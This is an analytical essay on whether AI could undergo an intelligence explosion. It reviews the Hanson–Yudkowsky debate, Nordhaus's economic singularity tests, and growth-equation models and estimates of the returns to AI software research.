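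Hanson objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not using the outside view to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differed in degree, and that what mattered was how well grounded each person's abstractions were. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how well others had done when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky suggested that they instead list the underlying events without labels such as "growth mode" and see how much they could infer about AI from those events. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak.

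Hanson is right that a causal model needs testing too, since a detailed story about an AI rewriting itself can still be wrong. But Yudkowsky is also right that a concept that has passed many tests may be unreliable under new conditions. Part of their dispute about method is empirical. A participant in one of the later discussions proposed collecting dated forecasts, sorting them by the kind of reasoning behind them, and checking which kind did best. We could then learn which method usually works, but we would still have to decide whether AI is a typical case.

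### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tries to turn his side of the debate into a research programme. He asks how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to develop better algorithms, faster computers or larger brains, which he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is a quantitative version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. He distinguishes it from a general economic speed-up, which could happen without any machine becoming cleverer than a person.

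He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

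The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same multiplication factor, k, from immediate neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew only the graph of past neutron levels could not have foreseen this, but Fermi could, because he understood the atoms. Yudkowsky says he does not mean the reactor as an analogy for AI, but it does support his view that theory can reveal dangers that past trends do not.

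He then describes three positions on the returns to thinking, each with its own evidence.

| Returns | Evidence offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below one, a "fizzle" | On many computing tasks, performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power | Each reinvestment adds less, and progress levels off |
| k slightly above one, a "combustion" | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades | Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work |
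| Immediate k far above one, an "explosion" | Human ancestors became much cleverer without ever longer periods of evolution | An AI improves itself quickly, before anyone has to build new chip factories |

In the logarithmic case, 1,000 units of work might improve a system by 9.97 points (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). If those points then count as extra work, the total improvement rises only to 9.98 points. In the explosive case, the first system with sustained returns could rewrite its software or buy more computers, then use its greater intelligence to find the next improvement.

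#### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky infers high returns from the pace of human evolution. He argues that if intelligence got much harder to improve at each stage, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. He therefore expects an AI's growth to be much steeper than human civilisation's.

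This evidence is indirect, because fossils record brain size rather than intelligence. In rough textbook figures, brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern humans, over two periods of around two million years each. Both gains were about 450 cubic centimetres, but the first doubled brain size and the second increased it by only half. Returns therefore look steady in absolute terms and falling in proportional terms.

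The length of a period is also a poor measure of effort. Natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later period, for instance because people had to compete with clever neighbours. In that case, each improvement could have become harder without taking longer. Yudkowsky's paper also has a section on a problem that Shulman and Bostrom raised against Chalmers, that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet.

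Even if we accept it, the evidence only describes how natural selection, which does not get cleverer, changes brains. To apply it to AI, we must also assume that the designer improves along with the design. Even then, Bostrom's model gives only exponential growth unless improvements also get easier.

Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the two evolutionary steps "incredibly oversimplified", though he says a more careful analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion. He admits that we know too little about possible thinking algorithms to make predictions as exact as Fermi's. He hopes to answer only broader questions, such as whether self-improvement would take off at all, and says we probably cannot know when an explosion would happen.

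Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down a curve for the returns it expects and say which historical observations would rule that curve out. He still rejects forecasts that simply extend the historical record. He cites the Lucas critique against this outside view, an argument in economics that past patterns may not survive a change in what caused them. For example, if drivers slow down because of a speed camera, records of their speed don't predict how they will drive once the camera is gone. Using history to eliminate theories makes the choice of reference class less important, but someone still has to decide what fossils or economic data imply about a machine.

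### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) built a growth model, derived the signs that an approaching singularity would produce, and looked for them in US data. By a singularity he means economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

The model's prediction depends on how easily information can replace inputs such as labour and materials. If it can replace them easily, businesses increasingly rely on computers and software, which improve quickly, and growth speeds up. Otherwise, whatever improves slowly holds the economy back, however cheap computing becomes. In the table below, capital means things like machines, buildings and software.

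| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No such overall shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, declining slightly | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
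| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall relative to output | Negative |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Wages rise ever faster | Growth of 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

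While revising the paper, Nordhaus dropped the tests on capital prices and wages and added two others. He tested whether capital can easily replace labour and found the evidence ambiguous. He also tested whether official statistics miss a surge in productivity and found no sign that they do. In the version published in a journal, Nordhaus (2021) still concluded that the singularity is not near.

Hanson praised this approach in *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that many other models of a singularity are possible, but thought Nordhaus had set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

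The tests examine the process in Nordhaus's model, which is not recursive self-improvement. In the simulation Hanson describes, technology improves at a constant 10 per cent a year, and growth accelerates only because capital gradually replaces labour. An AI that sped up its own development inside a laboratory might not affect national wages or productivity until late in the process. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that the US economy was not already accelerating, but weak evidence about what would happen once AI did most AI research. The dates of a century or more also assume that past trends continue at a steady rate, so they would be too late if the trends accelerated.

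#### The update to 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the tests every month. In July 2026, its *Tracking the economic singularity* followed twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's six: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information in capital. The lab dropped two of the others because they are hard to measure, and the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way it should move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but it would fall if machines eventually produce much more per unit of capital. His negative result on that test may therefore not have been evidence against a singularity.

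The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each of twelve indicators with the range of values likely if it had stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator in the top 20 per cent of that range counts as "mild evidence" and one in the top 5 per cent as "strong evidence". Two were strong, four mild and six neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. If nothing had changed since 2010, we would still expect two or three of the twelve to count as mild or strong by chance. Six did, but the two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends that Nordhaus found before modern AI. The lab warned in an earlier version of its page that such signs are consistent with explosive growth but do not prove that it is coming.

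The lab's director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, had been more optimistic in February. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. The economy had kept growing while adding only 181,000 jobs. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent growth looks more like 2009 than the 1990s. Output accelerated in the 1990s, whereas after the 2009 crisis measured productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell or slowed. Both sides use similar data and again disagree partly about which past case is the right comparison.

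The choice of period also affects the result of an outside view. Commenters in a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, contrast his results with those of David Roodman, who fitted a growth model to a much longer span of history and found acceleration. One commenter thinks recent decades of slow growth should count for more than Roodman's model allows, because periods of acceleration tend to cluster. Another says neither method is clearly more trustworthy.

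### Chollet's argument from the pace of science

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet uses science as his reference class. He argues that science already improves itself, because its discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, which scientists use to make more discoveries. The number of researchers and the power of their computers have grown exponentially, yet he sees roughly steady progress. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

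His reasons are that scientists make the easier discoveries first, larger fields make it harder for researchers to keep up with one another, and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. He expects a self-improving AI to meet similar obstacles, so that exponentially growing effort would again produce steady progress. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is the fizzle, where results grow only with the logarithm of the effort.

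Yudkowsky replied on his institute's website later that year. He broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up, but thought this had much to do with human institutions obstructing their own work. He added that a newborn child has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a program can copy learned information from another program. He doubted that we can infer how a single large computing system would scale from the difficulties of many separate human brains.

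The reply works better against some of Chollet's reasons than others. Copying would remove most of the time spent on education and might make it easier to share results. It would not make hard discoveries easy, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, as Thorstad also argues. To judge the reply, we would need to know how much of the slowdown comes from each cause, and we can't work that out from Chollet's figures for total effort and total progress because they combine all the causes.

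His measure of progress is also a judgement. Physicists can disagree about whether the transistor and the laser matter more than quantum mechanics, and nobody has a unit for adding up their importance. As with chess ratings, the choice of measure matters, since the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially over much of the same period.

### Whether the disagreement is philosophical

With so many cases, scales and periods to choose from, history may seem to contribute little to the conclusions people draw from it. Fisher and Severini (2025) take this view in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that debates about whether AI will transform society are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than about the technology itself.

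They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the change as inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, regard it as likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

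Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate must answer three questions, and that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof":

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- Over what period can we predict technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, stay steady or stagnate?

Some forecasters have fitted a favourite curve to the past. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a law of human thought from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis preferred S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005, he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but thinks that new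 technologies keep replacing old ones, so overall growth stays exponential. He and Modis can agree on the past data and still disagree about whether growth will level off.

But these examples also count against the thesis. Adams and Modis made forecasts that later events showed to be wrong. We can check over what period a method predicts well by applying it to older data and seeing where it fails. This doesn't fully answer the question about time frames, because a method that has worked for ten years may fail in the eleventh. But past data can't fully answer many questions that nobody calls philosophical, either.

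The question about the trajectory of progress is even more clearly empirical. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly. To assess which world we live in, they cite economists who estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. That estimate would be irrelevant if the question were purely philosophical. It does not settle the question, and neither do Thorstad's figures on drugs and crops, because total research effort could also grow.

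Their thesis fits the question about non-biological intelligence best. Someone who thinks that intelligence must be biological won't change their mind when a machine passes another test. But if an intelligence explosion is measured by what machines can design, whether one happens would not depend on whether intelligence must be biological, or on whether Floridi's doubts about artificial minds are right.

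A dispute is not philosophical just because it is "not liable to scientific proof". A forecast of next month's rainfall cannot be proved either, but evidence can make it more or less likely. Fisher and Severini are more convincing when they say that the debate cannot be reduced to empirical questions alone. Hanson and Yudkowsky knew the same history and still disagreed because they had different views about which concepts to apply to it.

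They also point out that companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable may race to build it first, and so help make it happen. A forecast of an intelligence explosion is then partly a forecast of how people will respond to such forecasts, and past growth rates are a poor guide to that.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

One of the critics that Fisher and Severini discuss, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks, accuses Kurzweil of "unscientific historicism". The word recalls Karl Popper, who used it for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper gives a short argument against this belief:

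1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.

He defends the middle step by arguing that if knowledge really grows, we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Someone who could state next year's theory and the reasons for believing it would already have made the discovery. He thinks this is true of any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results.

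An intelligence explosion would consist largely of new knowledge about how to build AI. Popper's argument therefore rules out scientifically forecasting what the decisive ideas will be, and it is a good reason to distrust a law of history that predicts a singularity on a fixed date. It applies equally to a confident forecast that no such ideas are left to find, because that is also a prediction about future knowledge.

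The argument still allows predictions of how fast something will improve. In 1975, nobody could have described the chips of 2005, but Moore's law gave a useful estimate of how many transistors they would have. Popper would have called this a trend rather than a law, because a trend continues only while the conditions behind it last. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the conditions behind earlier growth would last if AI did its own research.

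Popper also allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and gave economic theories as an example. The claim that an explosion would follow if AI did most AI research has this form. We can't test it by predicting what the AI will discover, but we can measure how much progress additional research has produced so far, and how that changes as AI does more of the work.

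## Growth models and the data used to estimate them

Economists have an equation for how much progress additional research produces, and several recent papers apply it to AI. The equation reduces the conditional claim about an explosion to a comparison between two numbers that researchers can try to estimate.

### From the claim to an equation

Ord starts from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. To apply it to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let L be the amount of research labour. The speed at which A rises is then

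dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

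With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. Jones explained steady growth by a rising population, which supplied ever more researchers. AI could supply them instead. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

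dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Better software now supplies more research labour, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. If λ equals β, the exponent is 1 and A grows exponentially. If λ is larger, percentage growth rises and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller, percentage growth falls. How λ compares with β is an exact version of Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment.

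Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, but not of intelligence. If A rose a millionfold, a laboratory would have a million times as many AI researchers, but they would not necessarily be cleverer than before. He thinks the model may still give a lower bound, because AI could also work on making systems more intelligent. But he says the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

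### How small differences change the result

Suppose the first doubling of A takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, which gives the following results.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Rise in A over five years | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.812 | 11,000-fold | Infinite after about 5.3 years |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 59-fold | Infinite after about 15 years |
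| 0 | 1 | 32-fold | Exponential for ever |
| −0.1 | 1.072 | 21-fold | Ever slower in percentage terms |

When λ − β is 0.1, the first three doublings take 1 year, 0.933 years and 0.871 years, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. When λ − β is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and the eleventh takes two years.

The cases of 0.1 and −0.1 lead to opposite long-run outcomes but start out almost the same. After a first doubling of 365 days, the next takes 341 days in one case and 391 in the other. Anyone who misjudged the efficiency of AI software by a few per cent could mistake one case for the other. Ord calls models of this kind "exquisitely sensitive" near the borderline, and says our measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

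Many papers use the ratio λ/β, called r, instead of the difference. Growth speeds up if r is above 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has to be above 1 for growth to speed up, so the two are easy to confuse. The ratio shows whether growth speeds up but not how soon. With a ratio of 1.2, A would reach infinity after about 29 years if β is 0.25 and λ is 0.3, but after nine and a half years if β is 0.8 and λ is 0.96.

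### The choice of equation

Economists usually raise A to a power because powers are convenient. With a power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that accelerating growth doesn't have to do this if the equation uses a different function. If dA/dt = A × log A, then A eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, A would square at equal intervals, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536.

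Ord thinks this equation is plausible if its two factors have different causes. A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred the same equation, partly because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

The two equations would be hard to tell apart using data. Suppose A rises tenfold from 22,000 on some scale. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, the percentage growth rate rises by 23 per cent. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.1, it rises by 26 per cent. A reaches infinity at a finite date only under the power equation, but no existing measure of AI progress is exact enough to distinguish these two increases.

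A blog post on Good's argument from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a much weaker relationship, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The writer, who has studied computational complexity, finds it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but accepts that we can't know for sure.

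The choice also affects what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "software intelligence explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people, but he requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion to some power of A. If A squared itself every year, its growth rate would rise only in proportion to log A, which rises more slowly than any power of A. A would therefore not be exploding by either definition, though most people would say it was.

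Whether A ever reaches infinity depends on the returns at every level of A, including levels that no system has reached. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Finding that 1 per cent more A raises the speed of progress by more than 1 per cent would be only limited evidence for an explosion.

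### The time around the loop

The equations above also assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but real improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time taken to go once round the feedback loop the "generation time". An agent might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, while a better way of training models takes months and a new technology for printing chips takes decades.

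He proves that A can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite period and the gains from them have no upper limit. If every trip takes at least a week, no more than 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the gains become.

The gains can even shrink, as long as they still add up without limit and the trips get shorter fast enough. Halving the length of each trip is fast enough, as in Solomonoff's example of ever faster computers. Trips of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on do not get shorter fast enough, because their total length has no limit.

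Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower loops also advance. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and then level off.

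This is a strong argument against singular growth, but not against an explosion in Good's sense. If each trip around the loop took a month and doubled A, A would rise about 4,000-fold in a year without reaching infinity in finite time. How short the loop can get is partly a practical question about training runs, experiments and factories. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

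### Estimates of the returns to software research

If A and L both grow at steady rates over some period, we can estimate λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β, which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. So λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

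Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency doubled 1.43 times a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings a year. Dividing 1.43 by 1.24 gives a return of 1.15, just above the threshold. But the 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to returns from 2.15 down to 0.68. The efficiency and staffing figures also come from mostly different years, a weakness that Tadepalli acknowledges in his own calculation.

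The result also depends on what counts as research effort. He lists several growth rates for it, and the table below shows the same estimate of efficiency growth divided by three of these rates in turn.

| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 23% | 4.8 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 136% | 1.15 |
| Staff at leading laboratories, plus computing power for experiments | 216% | 0.86 |

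To choose which row to use, we would have to decide whose work produces the improvements, and whether an experiment's computing power is part of the research effort or only a tool for it. We could not settle either question with better data on staff or chips.

Tadepalli compares his estimate with four earlier publications: Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

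| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in different domains | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

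Most of the central values are above 1, so the evidence slightly favours acceleration. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies wholly above 1, with a lower end of 1.07. Chess is the only field with a central value below 1, and it least resembles the work of a modern AI laboratory.

All of these estimates come from periods in which people did nearly all the research. To apply them to an explosion, we have to assume that another thousand AI researchers would add as much as another thousand people did. AI researchers might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because many would be copies of the same model, or less, because they could share everything they learned, and we can't tell which from the historical data.

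### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI systems that do research need computing power for experiments as well as for their own reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

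Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that one can't replace the other at all, just as a second driver doesn't help a taxi company with only one car. Above 1, increasing either input can raise output without limit, even if the other is fixed. In a standard formula that gives people and computing power equal weight, a hundredfold increase in researchers with fixed computing power would have the following effects.

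| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold, and never more than twofold with any number of researchers |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from changes in their relative prices. If companies shift strongly towards chips when chips become cheaper relative to salaries, chips and researchers can probably replace each other. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing power, the elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When they counted the computing power needed for experiments on the scale of the leading models, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

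One estimate implies that a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion, while the other implies that it would stop one immediately. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The estimates differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or must test their ideas at full scale, and price data cannot show which is true. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories find out by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, but note that this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

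Training can also be a bottleneck, because some improvements help only large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while those independent of scale contributed only a factor of 2.6. If only the scale-independent gains continued on a fixed stock of chips, the return to research would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

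In an extreme case, this could stop the loop. Suppose a model's capability equals its training computing power T times the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise A, but this increases capability only until A reaches T. After that, better algorithms have no effect until the company buys more chips.

But Cunningham and colleagues give another possible explanation for the historical pattern. Computing power was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for improvements that would work on larger models. If the stock of chips had been fixed, they might have looked for other improvements and found them. Because computing power kept growing throughout the period, we can't tell from the historical data which explanation is right.

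### How much a better model speeds up research

The standard equation assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work. For a very rough calculation, they split the product around the loop, which has to be above 1, into three numbers:

- the return to research, which is λ/β in Ord's notation
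- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent
- the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent

They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index works like a logarithm. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the index from many benchmarks. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them gives 6.5 for the last number, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

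The remaining number then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on this. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, the loop would need to be 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the loop would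 need to be about three and a half times as strong.

Replacing one published estimate with another reverses this result. Their list of evidence also includes an estimate by Ho (2026) that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of development are included. If research effort still triples, the return is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. The staff's fourfold gain would pass it. That does not show that the loop is already sustaining itself, because the staff's figure is probably too high and research effort may also have grown faster.

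The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In METR's note on the paper, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop once the parts of a system that AI cannot improve use most of the computing power, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. They think AI may help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster.

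### Capability and efficiency

The standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work AI does with a given amount of computing power.

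An explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. He estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

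Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing values for the six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli says the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to represent the published evidence.

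#### What would reduce the uncertainty

The outcome depends most on how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

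He means efficiency in running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory's chips can support. The best available estimate comes from the falling prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for better hardware, these prices imply that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and the leading laboratories' own models may have improved at a different rate. Settling the matter would require measurements of efficiency inside those laboratories, and of how it responds to more research.

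Without them, Tadepalli averages this estimate with three others, two from training language models and one from computer vision. He gives half the weight to the estimate from prices and a sixth to each of the others, which produces the return of 1.07. Equal weights would produce 0.92. Both sets of weights are defensible, and they put the central estimate on opposite sides of the threshold.

#### The return on capability

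Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person takes on tasks that AI completes half the time. These horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of their growth to better software. The share of research that a longer horizon automates depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. He fits a curve to METR's tasks of more than four hours and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.

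Only 15 tasks in that sample took more than four hours. Starting the curve at one hour instead gives about 30 per cent for each doubling. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

Tadepalli also needs a number for how easily work on one research task can replace work on another, and he notes that nobody has estimated it. He uses 0.61, which comes from a model of how AI might automate the economy. At that value, if AI could do nine-tenths of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about 370-fold. If work on one task could not replace work on another at all, the limit would be tenfold. The return on capability would then be 1.35 instead of 3.45, or 0.54 with the curve that starts at one hour.

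Tadepalli's finding is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, since it could become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today, when AI does only part of the research. Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if recent trends in efficiency and capability continued until people did very little of the research.

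His model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage would stop the loop. It never reaches full automation. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at that task.

### Which inputs are measured and which are chosen

The estimates combine measurements with assumptions that no measurement supports. The table below sets out the main inputs, with the data that would help.

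| Input | Present basis | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI software | Measured, but estimates differ by a factor of ten | Computing power used to train and run the newest models |
| Number of researchers | Measured as total staff | Separate counts of researchers and engineers |
| Growth of total research effort | Assumed by Cunningham and colleagues to equal the growth in efficiency | Laboratories' spending on staff, experiments and running AI models |
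| Effect of a better model on research | Staff's own estimates | Randomised trials with older and newer models |
| Share of long tasks in research | A curve fitted to 15 tasks | A list of real research tasks and how long they take people |
| How easily research tasks replace one another | Borrowed from models of the whole economy | Trials that vary how much AI labour each team has |
| Form of the equation | Chosen | Data could favour one form, but only over the range observed |
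| Amount of computing power | Fixed by assumption | None, because this defines the question |

AI labs already have much of the missing information. Anthropic, for example, has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. It published only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the results.

Economists hold computing power fixed to ask whether software alone could cause an explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two other possibilities, one in which AI also improves chip technology and another in which it expands chip production as well. Either could happen even if the software loop were too weak by itself. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. These loops are slower because building factories takes time. A return below 1 in the software models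 is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion within a few months than against one that takes decades.

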